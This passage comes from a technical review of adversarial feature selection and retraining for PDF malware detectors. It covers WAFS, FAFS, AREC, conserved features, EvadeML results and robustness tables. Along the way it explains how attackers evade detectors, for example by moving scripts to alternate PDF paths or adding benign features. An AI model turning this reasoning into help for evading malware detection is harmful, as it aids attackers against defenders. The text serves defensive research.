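Zhang and colleagues compared sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords. WAFS had higher average detection under attack than ordinary backward elimination and was only slightly worse when there was no attack. However, the results varied much more between runs than they had for spam. They suggest that the smaller training sets and the nonlinear boundary caused the greater variation.

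When the attacker had perfect knowledge, only a few of the differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the differences were larger, and WAFS was significantly better for sets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker could add more than three keywords. For the set of 91, the differences were not consistently significant across attack strengths.

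Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAFS outperformed the ordinary method in most cases. That is true of the averages, but the evidence is clearly weaker for PDFs than for spam. The PDF evidence is weakest when the attacker knows the detector, the case where hardness of evasion has its most direct meaning.

### Features with higher values in malware

In the PDF experiment, WAFS improved robustness by mainly selecting keywords that occurred more often, on average, in malicious files than in legitimate ones. This made evasion harder because the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. For example, the attacker could add fonts to a malicious file to match legitimate files that contain many, but could not remove a script that legitimate files lack.

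No one had told WAFS to prefer such features. It found them because detectors that relied on them survived the simulated attacks better, which is an encouraging result for automatic selection. (Later detectors use monotone features, which attackers can raise but not lower, by design.)

Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter method could use the same idea, without training or attacking any detectors, by favouring features with low values in legitimate files. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

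WAFS's preference for certain features is only as reliable as its assumptions about what attackers can change. EvadeML can also delete and swap objects, so it can lower some of the counts that WAFS treated as impossible to lower. A defender who uses WAFS therefore has to list the possible changes correctly before selecting features.

### Where the simulated attack falls short

WAFS's gradient attack needs a detector whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network or an SVM with a suitable kernel. It doesn't work on decision trees or random forests because their scores change in jumps and are constant in between, so there is no useful gradient to follow. For these detectors, Zhang and colleagues suggest a black-box search, such as a genetic algorithm, but expect it to take much more computation.

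They also discuss how to close the gap between feature vectors and files. A defender could start with transformations known to work on real samples, such as those in a tool that disguises malware code, and limit the simulated attacker to them. This might miss the smallest change in feature space, but every evading vector would come from a file that exists.

Running real attacks inside a wrapper would be impractically slow, because each of the 56 million attacks in the earlier calculation would become a search with sandbox checks. A defender could reduce the number of features first, attack only a sample of the malware, or run real attacks only on a short list of candidate feature sets. Each of these shortcuts would make the estimate of hardness less complete.

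### Cheaper versions without a wrapper

*Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks* (Wu and Li, 2018) proposed a filter version called FAFS. It builds on minimum redundancy and maximum relevance (mRMR), a popular filter method that rewards features closely related to the label and penalises those that repeat information from features already chosen. FAFS adds robustness under attack to these criteria.

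The addition matters because ordinary mRMR can work against security. In the eight-word example, the first word already separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. The usual form of the score subtracts redundancy from relevance, so every remaining spam word then scores zero, the same as a word unrelated to spam.

Wu and Li compared FAFS with mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and WAFS on spam and PDF data, against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. They report that FAFS performed better under attack and ran faster, with comparable accuracy. This suggests that a wrapper may not be necessary. But an attacker with perfect knowledge may still be unable to produce working files, and the ranking might differ under another kind of attacker. Huang, Wu and Li (2023) continued this work on filter methods in *Research on filter-based adversarial feature selection against evasion attacks*.

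Another possible shortcut is stability, meaning that selection returns much the same features when the training data change slightly. Zhang and colleagues thought that its connection with security might lead to a measure of security that takes less computation. *Robusta* (2021), which uses reinforcement learning to select robust features, reports that a stable selection algorithm chose a consistent set of features but produced a detector that resisted attacks poorly. One would expect this if the same features are fragile in every sample of the data, since a stable algorithm could then select them consistently.

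### Successors up to 2026

None of WAFS's direct successors up to 2026 appears to have been tested on altered malware that still worked. The most direct is AREC, which Zhang, Li and Ren (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, built around the same objective. (This is Fuyong Zhang; the first author of the WAFS paper is Fei Zhang.)

AREC runs forward selection to the end and keeps the set from every step, so each set contains the previous one plus one more feature. It trains an SVM on each set. In the experiments, it discarded the smaller sets and drew three of the remaining SVMs at random to vote on each sample, so the attacker had no single fixed boundary to study.

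Zhang, Li and Ren used spam, PDF malware and handwritten digits to compare AREC with a single SVM, a WAFS detector that used half the features, and an ensemble of 100 SVMs trained on random halves of the features. Their PDF results give some independent support to WAFS. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the WAFS detector was clearly harder to evade than the single SVM or the random ensemble, and AREC was harder still, requiring almost twice as many feature changes as either of those two. On the digits, though, the WAFS detector performed about the same as the single SVM and the random ensemble, so its advantage may depend on the data.

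The attacks followed gradients in feature space, as in the original experiments. Because AREC's votes change from one draw to the next, the attacker mostly used the average gradient of all the SVMs. This is a sensible way to attack it, but the random choice also lets an attacker succeed by retrying, which a test of average hardness does not measure. If a file gets through 30% of the draws, an attacker who can submit it ten times has about a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. Someone who sends the same file to many targets gets those extra chances without any additional work.

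AREC also requires all the computation of WAFS and more, because it needs the whole sequence of feature sets. Zhang, Li and Ren list this as a limitation and suggest backward elimination as a partial remedy when there are many initial features. Backward elimination would save time only because AREC discards the smallest sets, which forward selection has to build first.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, which scores features one at a time, likewise draws detectors at random. Its evaluation used no malware, only 600 artificial samples with ten random numbers each as features. The simulated attack succeeded every time against a single SVM and 32.49% of the time against the full method. Removing feature selection raised the success rate to 51.45%, more than removing either the random choice of detectors or the noise added in training did. However, these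 samples represent malware poorly, because an attacker can change every feature freely without having to keep a program working.

*Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is less closely related to WAFS. It combined several selection methods on network data and tested the resulting detectors against evasion. The best results came from using more varied data, carefully chosen features that included timing, and training on attacked samples. Because the study changed all of these together, it is unclear how much feature selection contributed by itself.

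Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether ordinary feature reduction might be enough. They tried four reduction methods with five learning algorithms on a malware dataset with more than 11,000 samples, over 260 features and 16 classes. Their attacks flipped training labels, planted a hidden trigger in the data, or added the same number to every feature of the test samples.

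All four selection methods reduced the loss of accuracy in every attack on SVMs, but none consistently helped random forests. For a nearest-neighbour detector, one common method made the loss much worse when the attack added the same number to every feature. Selection by permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled, gave some of the most consistent gains across the five algorithms. However, adding one number to every feature has no obvious counterpart in a working program, and Meymani and Razavi-Far leave evasion attacks to future research.

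## Finding the features that malware cannot lose

WAFS requires the defender to list what attackers can change. Another approach is to remove parts of working malware and see which ones it can do without. Tong, Li and colleagues did this with malicious PDFs in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017), the first version of their 2019 paper on realizable attacks. They call the features that must stay "conserved", by analogy with the conserved regions of viral proteins, which matter in designing vaccines. Earlier researchers studying evasion had doubted that malware has such features, or that a defender could use them.

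### What makes a feature conserved

The 2017 version called a feature conserved if evasion attacks leave it unchanged. But an attack may leave a feature unchanged simply because changing it would not lower the score. The 2019 version instead calls a feature conserved if changing it, and nothing else, destroys the malicious function.

In the small PDF with a script under /OpenAction/JS, deleting the script turns that feature from 1 to 0 and leaves a harmless document, so the feature is conserved. But the attacker can move the script to another place from which the PDF reader also runs scripts. The malware then works without the original feature, though the move changes a second one. So an attacker can remove a conserved feature if another change compensates for it.

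The definition covers only features with values of 0 or 1. Tong and colleagues say it is unclear how to define conservation for real-valued features. Whether an attacker can change a file's page count, for example, depends on the direction and size of the change. Xu and colleagues added 67 pages to a malicious file and it still worked, but with no pages it would presumably not open. If the feature records only whether the file has any pages, an attacker can change it only by removing them all, so whether it is conserved has a definite answer. PDFRate-B, which turns every measurement into 0 or 1, can therefore have conserved features in this sense, but the real-valued PDFRate-R cannot.

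### Needed by malware and typical of malware

A conserved feature may be just as common in benign files as in malicious ones, in which case its presence barely helps a detector distinguish them. For example, every PDF needs a list of pages, so deleting /Pages breaks malicious and benign files alike.

The opposite case is more dangerous for a defender. Tong and colleagues point out that features strongly correlated with malice, such as whether a PDF has an author, often come from attackers' "laziness". Someone who produces malicious files in bulk has little reason to fill in the author field. A detector trained on such files can learn to treat a missing author as a sign of malware, which improves its accuracy only until attackers start filling in the field. The 2017 version of the paper used a different example, the amount of harmless content in the file.

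Four features of a PDF show the possible combinations:

| Feature | Does the malware need it? | Does it help separate malicious from benign files? |
|---|---|---|
| /OpenAction/JS | Yes, if the script is there | Yes |
| /Pages | Yes | Hardly |
| No author name | No | Yes |
| /Type (labels the root object) | No | Hardly |

A defender can estimate the values in the last column from a collection of labelled files. Filling in the middle column requires an experiment on a working file, because a shared property produces the same statistics whether it is essential or incidental.

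### Deleting and replacing objects

The procedure that Tong and colleagues describe uses two tools. A modified version of pdfrw, a software library for PDFs, reads a file into its tree of objects and packs the objects into a new file. The Cuckoo sandbox opens the new file and looks for a malware signature, which here means a known pattern of malicious behaviour. For each seed, the procedure starts with two empty lists, one for conserved features and one for non-conserved features.

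The procedure first deletes the object at one structural path, repacks the rest and runs the result. If the sandbox still detects a signature, the malware did not need the object, and the path goes on the non-conserved list. If the signature has disappeared, the path becomes a candidate for the conserved list. When several objects share a path, the procedure deletes them all together, because otherwise the feature would stay at 1.

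The method also records which features depend on others as it deletes them. In the small PDF, deleting /OpenAction also removes its dependents, /OpenAction/S and /OpenAction/JS. A single change to a file therefore often affects more than one feature. The method identifies /OpenAction as conserved mainly because of its dependents.

The procedure then tests each candidate again by replacing it with an object from a benign PDF and running the new file. If the signature is still there, the path moves to the non-conserved list. This second test is useful because deletion can break a file when a PDF reader requires some object in that position, even if any object would do. Suppose a reader cannot open a file with no /Pages/Kids, the list of individual pages, but runs the script when a page from a benign document is there instead. The deletion test would make /Pages/Kids a candidate, but the replacement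 test would move it to the non-conserved list.

When the benign object is inserted at the same path, this second test is stricter than the definition. In the example, changing /Pages/Kids from 1 to 0 breaks the file, so the feature is conserved under the definition, but the procedure discards it because its content is interchangeable. The result also depends on which benign object is used. Replacing the page list with a font would presumably break any PDF, while replacing it with a complete page list from another document probably would not.

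The deletion and replacement tests need few sandbox runs per seed. A file with 11 paths needs 11 runs for the deletions and at most 11 more for the replacements, while EvadeML, as Tong and colleagues configured it, can run 960 variants of a single seed (48 in each of 20 generations). The tests depend on the seeds and on which properties the detector records, but they don't use the detector's score, so a defender doesn't have to repeat them every time the detector's weights change. WAFS has to attack each newly trained detector again.

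### Merging the results from many seeds

Different seeds give different lists of features, but a detector needs a single list. For example, one file may start its script from /OpenAction and another from /Names/JavaScript, and neither needs the other's path. Keeping only the features that every seed needs would discard both paths and might leave little more than /Pages, while keeping every feature that at least one seed needs would include features peculiar to individual files.

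Tong and colleagues start from the full union and then eliminate features by a kind of vote. For each feature, they count the seeds in which it is conserved and the seeds in which it is non-conserved. The feature goes if

(number of seeds in which it is non-conserved) ≥ β × (number in which it is conserved),

and its dependents go with it. They set β to 3.

Suppose there are 50 seeds and a feature is conserved in 10 of them, so the limit is 3 × 10 = 30. If the feature is non-conserved in 25 other seeds, it stays. If it is non-conserved in 31, it goes, along with its dependents. (At exactly 30 the algorithm as printed removes it, while the text beside it says "greater than", which would keep it.)

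A feature stays if malware needs it in more than a quarter of the seeds that contain it. Tong and colleagues used 40 seeds, so a feature present in all of them would have to be conserved in at least 11. A low threshold makes sense when attackers can do the same thing in several ways, because only some of the files then depend on each one.

Seeds that lack a feature don't affect whether it is kept, since they have nothing to delete. A path that occurs in only one seed is therefore kept if that seed needs it. In a larger and more varied collection, this could let in many accidental features, so a defender might also want to require a minimum number of seeds per feature.

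Removing the dependents can also go wrong. A PDF can use /OpenAction for harmless purposes, such as opening the document at a particular page. If all 40 seeds have /OpenAction, but 10 use it to start their script and the other 30 use it only to choose a page, the vote is 10 to 30. Both /OpenAction and /OpenAction/JS are then removed, even though the 10 files that have /OpenAction/JS would stop working without it. Voting on each dependent separately would avoid this.

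Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated attack may keep every feature on the merged list and still remove something a particular file needs, because all seeds share the same list.

### The conserved features of three detectors

The procedure reduced SL2013's 6,087 features to 8. Tong and colleagues also identified 7 conserved features among Hidost's 961 and 4 among PDFRate-B's 135.

| SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate-B |
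|---|---|---|
| /Names | /Names | count_javascript |
| /Names/JavaScript | /Names/JavaScript | count_js |
| /Names/JavaScript/Names | /Names/JavaScript/Names | count_page |
| /Names/JavaScript/JS | /Names/JavaScript/JS | count_box_other |
| /OpenAction | /OpenAction/JS | |
| /OpenAction/JS | /OpenAction/S | |
| /OpenAction/S | /Pages | |
| /Pages | | |

Seven of the eight SL2013 features belong to /OpenAction or /Names/JavaScript, two ways of running JavaScript when a document opens. The entries in /Names/JavaScript hold scripts that apply to the whole document. /Names and /OpenAction can also lead to harmless content, so on their own they are weaker signs of malware than the paths below them. The eighth feature, /Pages, is unrelated to scripts. Hidost's list is the same but omits /OpenAction itself.

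In PDFRate-B, two of the four features record whether the keywords for JavaScript occur, and count_page records whether there are any pages. Tong and colleagues found these features indirectly, by deleting the objects at SL2013's conserved paths and noting which of PDFRate-B's features changed. This is quick, but it can only find features that change when one of those eight paths is deleted, so it misses anything that SL2013 does not record.

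It can also pick up side effects, and count_box_other may be one. The name suggests that it counts page boxes of non-standard size. A page box sets the dimensions of a page. Deleting /Pages removes the pages along with their boxes, which turns the feature to 0. But if the feature does count these boxes, an attacker could presumably also turn it to 0 by giving the page a standard size. The malware would still work, so the feature would not be conserved under the definition.

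### What sparse selection picks instead

Tong and colleagues tested whether ordinary feature selection could find these features without a sandbox. It might, since most of the features concern scripts, which are more common in malicious PDFs. They used a linear SVM with an ℓ1 penalty and controlled how many features were kept by adjusting the parameter C, which sets the weight of training errors relative to the penalty.

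They first adjusted C until each detector kept as many features as it had conserved ones. They then relaxed C until each detector kept all its conserved features.

| Detector | Conserved features | Of these, found in an ℓ1 selection of equal size | Features ℓ1 had to keep to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate-B | 4 | 1 | 83 |

For SL2013, finding three of the eight conserved features is far better than chance, as eight features drawn at random from 6,087 would almost never include even one. The features chosen statistically do overlap with those malware needs to function, but too little to be useful here. The selection had to grow to 510 features, about 64 for every conserved one, to include all eight. For PDFRate-B, it had to keep 61% of the detector's features to include all the conserved ones.

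Two things probably explain the gap. Some conserved features, like /Pages, hardly separate the classes, so keeping them barely improves the accuracy that the method rewards. Others nearly duplicate one another. If a file with a script under /OpenAction/JS almost always also has /OpenAction/S, the penalty favours keeping one and dropping the other, much as accuracy-based selection dropped six of the eight spam words. This duplication makes the result for equal-sized sets look slightly worse than it is, because a selection can miss a conserved path and still contain its near-duplicate.

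The features that ℓ1 chooses separate ordinary malicious and benign files better than the eight conserved features do. However, EvadeML easily evades a detector built on the ℓ1 features, while it never evaded one built on the conserved eight.

### How far the search is automatic

Once the tools are running, nobody has to read a PDF or understand an exploit, but people still choose the seeds, the behaviour that counts as malicious, the benign objects for the replacement test and the value of β. Tong and colleagues also tried feature lists that experts had drawn up, which usually, but not always, made a detector robust. They leave open how much small differences between lists matter.

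The procedure can examine only malware that its tools can process, so it cannot identify conserved features in malware that the sandbox fails to trigger. *Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers*, a short presentation of EvadeML, describes a trial with 50 malicious PDFs that the Cuckoo sandbox recognised as malware (with Windows 7 and Adobe Reader 8.1.1) and that pdfrw could repack correctly. The lists of conserved features come from 40 of the 500 seeds in the main EvadeML study, and these seeds exploit only two flaws.

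A faulty parser is the easiest problem to notice. If repacking damages a file, every variant fails in the sandbox, and every feature looks conserved. Repacking the unchanged seed and running it once is enough to detect this. A parser can remove one piece of a PDF and leave the rest intact because the format consists of separate objects. A compiled program is harder to take apart this way, since removing almost any piece of code may stop it from running.

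Errors in the sandbox are harder to see. If it misses behaviour that is still there, a harmless feature ends up on the conserved list, and a detector may then rely on something the attacker can change. The procedure has some protection against occasional misses. Suppose the sandbox misses 5% of working variants at random. A dispensable path looks conserved in one seed only if the sandbox misses twice, once after deletion and once after replacement, which happens 0.25% of the time. If all 40 seeds contain the path, this error would have to occur in about eleven of them for the path to survive the vote, but if only three seeds contain it, one error is enough.

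Neither safeguard catches misses that happen consistently. If deleting an object makes the reader software show a warning that a person would click away, and nobody is there to click, the sandbox will record no malicious behaviour for any seed. The object will then be wrongly listed as conserved. Signs of this error would be that the feature has no apparent link to the exploit and that working malware eventually appears without it. The opposite error happens when a signature is so broad that a file still counts as malicious after it has stopped doing harm, which leaves essential features off the list.

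The definition of a conserved feature does not account for equivalent substitutes, and a perfect sandbox would not fix this. For example, the list for SL2013 contains two separate routes for starting a script. Each is conserved in files that use only that route, but an attacker can switch from one to the other. PDFs can also run scripts from other places, such as an action attached to a single page. After such a switch, a defender would see malware that has lost a conserved feature and gained another feature. Tong and colleagues tested an attack that puts JavaScript in paths the detectors do not use. One way to respond is to merge substitutes into a single feature.

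A new type of exploit can work with almost none of the features on the list. About 14% of the malicious files in Tong and colleagues' data contain no JavaScript. If such a file attacks the PDF reader through, say, a damaged font, the only feature on the SL2013 list that it is sure to have is /Pages, which benign files also have. Defenders can monitor this problem without a sandbox by tracking the share of newly confirmed malicious files that have none of the script-related features. If that share rises, the list needs new seeds. The 14% suggests that the 40 seeds, chosen for two flaws, were already too narrow a sample of the collection they came from.

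Because the definition of a conserved feature is "unilateral", it misses features that are conserved only jointly. Suppose a malware author puts the same script under both /OpenAction and /Names/JavaScript. If either copy is deleted, the other can still run, so neither path counts as conserved, even though deleting both would make the file harmless. If the procedure leaves each deleted object out while it tests the next, which the phrase "sequentially deleted" would allow, the copy it tests last looks conserved and the other does not. Backup copies also count as votes against the paths when the seeds are merged, so if they became common, /OpenAction/JS could drop off the list while malware still depended on it.

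Testing every pair of paths would find cases where the malware still works after losing either path alone but fails after losing both. This takes only 55 more runs for a file with 11 paths, but 19,900 for a file with 200. A faster check is to delete everything on a seed's non-conserved list at once and run what is left, which takes 40 runs for 40 seeds. If the malware no longer works, some of the deleted features were jointly necessary, and restoring them in halves would narrow down which.

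## Training a detector with conserved features held fixed

The deletion and replacement tests give a defender a short list of conserved features. The simplest way to use it is to train a detector on those features alone. The alternative is to keep every feature but train against a simulated attacker who may change anything except the conserved ones. Tong and colleagues tried both, and only the second produced a detector that could be practical.

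### A detector with eight inputs

Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 using only its eight conserved features. EvadeML failed against it on every test seed, but the detector did poorly on ordinary files. With its threshold set to flag 4% of benign PDFs, it missed about 11% of malicious ones. A 4% false-positive rate means 40,000 false alarms per million benign files, compared with about 110 for the full detector in Šrndić and Laskov's own test.

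Eight binary features allow at most 256 vectors, and far fewer occur in practice because some paths depend on others. A harmless form that runs a script when opened can have the same eight values as an exploit in the same place, and the detector must then give both the same score. The removed features are easy for an attacker to change, but they also distinguish many such files in ordinary traffic.

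Tong and colleagues chose the 4% false-positive rate to match an even simpler detector, which checks only whether a PDF contains JavaScript. In their data, 4% of benign files and 86% of malicious files contain it. (In a separate set of 5,000 benign PDFs found through Google, 3% did.) At the same false-positive rate, the eight conserved features catch about three more of every hundred malicious files, so the sandbox procedure found only a little beyond the presence of JavaScript.

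EvadeML could not evade the one-feature detector either. This probably has more to do with EvadeML than with the detector, since random edits to PDF objects are a poor way to hide a script while keeping it working. Attacks designed to do this can defeat detectors that use only conserved features.

### Attack, add and retrain

The second approach builds on iterative retraining, which Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned into a general procedure:

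1. Train a detector on the original data.
2. Attack it, starting from the malicious training examples.
3. Add the resulting vectors to the training data, labelled malicious and without duplicates, and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack produces nothing new, or for a fixed number of rounds.

Retraining once is usually not enough, because the new detector has new weaknesses. The attack has to run again on each version.

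The procedure also has a mathematical justification. Let β stand for the detector's parameters, let l be the loss (a penalty for a wrong or doubtful decision), and let O(β, x) be the vector that the attacker would send instead of x against that detector. The defender would like to minimise

L_A(β) = Σ l(x) over benign examples + Σ l(O(β, x)) over malicious examples + a penalty on the size of β.

This is hard to minimise directly because the attacker's response changes whenever β does. But if retraining has stopped because the attack produces no new examples, the training data already contain the attacker's best response to the final detector. They also contain the original malicious examples and the responses to earlier detectors, which cannot reduce the total loss because losses are never negative. The ordinary training loss is therefore at least as large as L_A, so keeping it low also keeps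 L_A low.

Li and colleagues compared retraining with the optimiser from Li and Vorobeychik's earlier work on word substitution. The optimiser accounts for the attacker's response directly but can handle only 10 to 30 features. On Enron emails with 30 features, retraining performed almost as well and ran much faster. It typically stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

The guarantee covers only the attack that O describes. If O changes feature vectors and the real attacker changes files, one can't conclude anything about the real attacker from a low L_A. The guarantee also applies only to the training examples, not to new malware, and it fails if the defender removes or reweights the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and benign. In the PDF experiments, Tong and colleagues attacked only 40 of the malicious training files in each round, which narrows the guarantee further.

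They used retraining because it works with any learning algorithm and any attack. Most other effective defences need continuous features or a particular kind of model, such as a neural network, and SL2013 has neither. Retraining also let them compare two attacks fairly by swapping one for the other in step 2 and changing nothing else.

### What the simulated attacker may change

The feature-space attack is still the one described at the start. It begins with a malicious file's vector x_M and minimises f(x) + λ c(x_M, x), the detector's score plus λ for each changed feature. To take account of conserved features, Tong and colleagues added one condition:

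xᵢ = x_M,i for every conserved feature i.

A detector with three features shows the difference this makes. A PDF can have the entries JS (the script) and S (the type of action) under /Names/JavaScript. In SL2013's training data, every file with one of these entries also has the other. But in the sandbox tests, malware worked without S and not without JS, and EvadeML deleted S in some of its successful attacks.

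Suppose the third feature is metadata, and the detector has learned

f = 1.0 × JS + 1.0 × S − 1.2 × metadata − 0.5.

JS and S have equal weights because the training data doesn't distinguish them. A malicious file with both entries and no metadata has the vector (1, 1, 0) and a score of 1.5. With λ = 0.4, each change adds 0.4 to the attacker's objective.

Without the extra condition, all three changes are worth making for the attacker. Deleting JS and deleting S each lower the score by 1.0, and adding metadata lowers it by 1.2. The attacker ends at (0, 0, 1), with a score of −1.7 and an objective of −0.5. But many benign files have this same vector, which describes an ordinary document with metadata and no script. Retraining then adds the vector to the data as malware, so the detector must either get this example wrong or start flagging those files.

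If JS has to stay at 1, the attacker deletes S, adds metadata and stops at (1, 0, 1). The score is −0.7, so this vector evades too, and a real attacker could produce a working file to match it. Retraining can fix the weakness by moving the weight from S to JS:

f = 2.0 × JS + 0 × S − 1.2 × metadata − 0.5.

The new vector now scores 0.3, which counts as malicious. Every original training file keeps its score, because JS and S were always equal in those files. In the next round, the attacker gains nothing by deleting S, and adding metadata gives (1, 1, 1), which also scores 0.3, so no evading vector is left.

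With thousands of features, the conflict with benign files is rarely this exact, but Tong and colleagues give similar reasons why the unconstrained attack is weak. Some of the vectors it produces describe files that would no longer be malicious, which adds noise to the training data. It can also miss realistic attacks, because a vector that breaks the malware often scores better on the attack's objective.

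### Searching one feature at a time

In a linear detector like this one, each change has a fixed effect, so the attacker can consider the features separately. In SL2013's nonlinear detector, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the vector. Tong and colleagues used a search called coordinate greedy, which picks a feature at random, tries its other value, keeps the change if the objective falls, and continues until no single change helps.

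The search can end at a vector that no single change would improve but that two changes together would. It therefore runs from several random starting points and keeps the best result. To cover searches that sometimes miss the best attack, Li and colleagues add a term to their bound that depends on how often this happens. In their experiments, a few restarts made such misses rare.

Holding the conserved features fixed makes the search slightly easier, since it can skip them, and rules out one important kind of unrealistic change. But 6,079 of SL2013's 6,087 features remain free, so the simulated attacker can still build feature vectors that no PDF could have. For example, it can keep a path while deleting the object that the path runs through.

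Holding conserved features fixed during training excludes some realistic attacks. Each conserved feature must keep its value, whether 1 or 0, so a simulated attacker whose script starts from /OpenAction cannot replace that route with one under /Names/JavaScript. The sandbox tests justify keeping a needed feature at 1, but they don't justify preventing an attacker from adding a conserved feature that the file lacks. A less restrictive version could allow switches between known routes, but the defender would have to list which routes can replace which.

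### The PDF experiment

The files came from Contagio, the public archive that Xu and colleagues had used for EvadeML. According to the 2017 version, the training set for SL2013 had 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign PDFs, and the test set had 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign. Of the 500 seeds suitable for EvadeML, 400 were in the training set and 100 in the test set. Tong and colleagues drew 40 of the 400 at random for retraining and kept all 100 test seeds for the final attack.

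They used EvadeML both to train detectors and to test them. Using it as the training attack in step 2 gave a benchmark for what retraining could achieve with real, working files. For the test, they ran EvadeML from the 100 test seeds against every finished detector, including those trained only against feature-space attacks, to see whether training against these more convenient attacks would protect against one that produces working files.

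The two training attacks differ greatly in speed. Retraining SL2013 on EvadeML needed only 10 rounds but took about six days on two servers, because each variant has to run in the sandbox and the search takes longer as the detector improves. After the tenth round, EvadeML could no longer produce an evading variant from any of the 40 training seeds.

Feature-space retraining doesn't require a sandbox, but it can take hundreds of rounds. In the 2017 version, retraining SL2013 with its conserved features fixed took 220 rounds and added 4,461 vectors. Tong and colleagues set λ to 0.005, which makes the attack strong because it is penalized very little for changing features. A smaller λ gave a more robust detector but slowed training so much that the total time approached that of retraining on EvadeML.

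### How often EvadeML failed

The table gives each detector's evasion robustness, which is the share of the 100 test seeds that fail to evade it. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly defines it as the share that evade, but the next sentence gives the intended meaning.) The last column is for a version that held fixed only the conserved features involving JavaScript, which are four of SL2013's eight conserved features by Tong and colleagues' labels.

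| Detector | Original | Feature-space retraining | Retraining on EvadeML | Feature-space, conserved features fixed | Feature-space, only JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% | 53% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | 96% | Undefined | Undefined |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tong and colleagues reported the bug in EvadeML to Xu and colleagues, and the 16% figure for SL2013 is from after the correction. Hidost did worse than SL2013, even though Hidost merges paths.

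Ordinary feature-space retraining made the two detectors that use structural paths much more robust, but EvadeML still succeeded 38% of the time against one and 30% against the other. Holding the conserved features fixed reduced its success rate to 13% against SL2013 and to zero against Hidost. This was a small change to the training attack, involving only eight of 6,087 features for SL2013, so the result strongly supports the idea that a simulated attack should not alter the malware's essential parts.

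The scores of the attacked files also support this. In the 2017 version, the median score after ordinary feature-space retraining was only slightly above the threshold, which means many of the files that SL2013 still caught had nearly evaded it. With the conserved features fixed, the median was just under 1, and at least three quarters of the scores were above the threshold.

For PDFRate-R, by contrast, feature-space retraining raised robustness from 2% to 100% without any conserved features. In this test, PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML on every seed before any retraining, because turning each measurement into 0 or 1 had already removed whatever EvadeML was exploiting. A defender might reasonably try a similar change of features before a long programme of retraining.

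### Can statistics stand in for the sandbox?

Tong and colleagues also tried to protect important features without running any malware. In the 2017 version, they penalized the simulated attacker for changing features. The penalty was 0.5 for a feature at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones, and 0.05 for any other feature. They assumed that features typical of malware are more likely to be necessary to it.

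After retraining against this attacker, SL2013 had an evasion robustness of 10%, compared with 16% before retraining and 60% (62% in the final paper) after retraining with a uniform penalty for changing features. This fits the earlier finding that statistics are a poor way to identify conserved features. For example, JS and S under /Names/JavaScript have identical statistics in the training data, so this rule must give them the same penalty.

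The comparison isn't entirely fair, however. The uniform penalty of 0.005 per change was at most a tenth of the penalty under the frequency rule. The frequency rule therefore made the attacker weaker overall, and training against a weak attacker tends to produce a weak detector. A better test would reduce all the frequency rule's penalties by the same factor.

In another experiment in the 2017 version, Tong and colleagues built training examples directly by combining the conserved features of malicious PDFs with the features of benign ones, which imitates malware hidden in an ordinary document. Adding 4,496 of these vectors and retraining SL2013 again raised its robustness from 87% to 94%. This method requires no search, but the vectors need not come from working files.

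### The cost at low false-positive rates

Almost every retrained detector kept an AUC above 99% on files that nobody had altered. The losses are at very low false-positive rates, where Tong and colleagues show them as curves and describe them in words:

| Method | Performance at very low false-positive rates |
|---|---|
| Conserved features as the only inputs | Poor; about 11% of malware missed even at a rate of 4% |
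| Feature-space retraining | Worse than the original for all four detectors |
| Retraining on EvadeML | Close to the original for SL2013 |
| Feature-space retraining, conserved features fixed | Close to the original for SL2013; better than ordinary feature-space retraining for Hidost and PDFRate-B |

Tong and colleagues described the improvement for Hidost as significant in their conference talk. We would expect an improvement from the three-feature example, because an attacker who has to keep the script produces fewer vectors that look like harmless documents.

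The losses from feature-space retraining are hardest to justify for PDFRate-B, because the original detector already stopped EvadeML every time. Retraining made it perform worse on ordinary files and brought no measured benefit. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered some of the lost performance.

When retraining makes a detector perform worse on ordinary files, the content of the added malicious vectors seems to matter more than their number. Retraining SL2013 with its conserved features fixed added 4,461 vectors, which raised the ratio of malicious to benign training examples from about 1.25 to more than two. The retrained detector still performed about as well on ordinary files as the original.

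The test set is too small to show how the detectors perform at the low false-alarm rates a large mail system needs. With 4,459 benign files, a single false alarm is a rate of about 0.022%, twice the rate that Šrndić and Laskov reported for SL2013. At the far left of the curves, the comparison between methods depends on a handful of files.

### How precise the percentages are

With 100 test seeds, a robustness of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. The interval for 96% is about 90% to 98%, so the advantage of retraining SL2013 on EvadeML over fixing its conserved features could be small. A score of 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 96%. The gap between 62% and 87% is much too wide to come from the choice of seeds alone.

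These intervals assume that the seeds are independent trials, which is optimistic. Each seed exploits one of two flaws in Adobe's reader. EvadeML also saves sequences of edits that worked on one seed and tries them on others, and Xu and colleagues found that the same sequence often works on many seeds. Retraining also involves chance, because both the draw of 40 seeds and the order of the search are random, so a second run could produce a somewhat different detector.

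### Automatic selection against a simple rule

Someone who knows PDFs could skip the sandbox procedure and hold only the JavaScript features fixed when simulating attacks. This made Hidost much less robust than fixing the full automatic list did (53% compared with 100%), but it made SL2013 more robust (100% compared with 87%).

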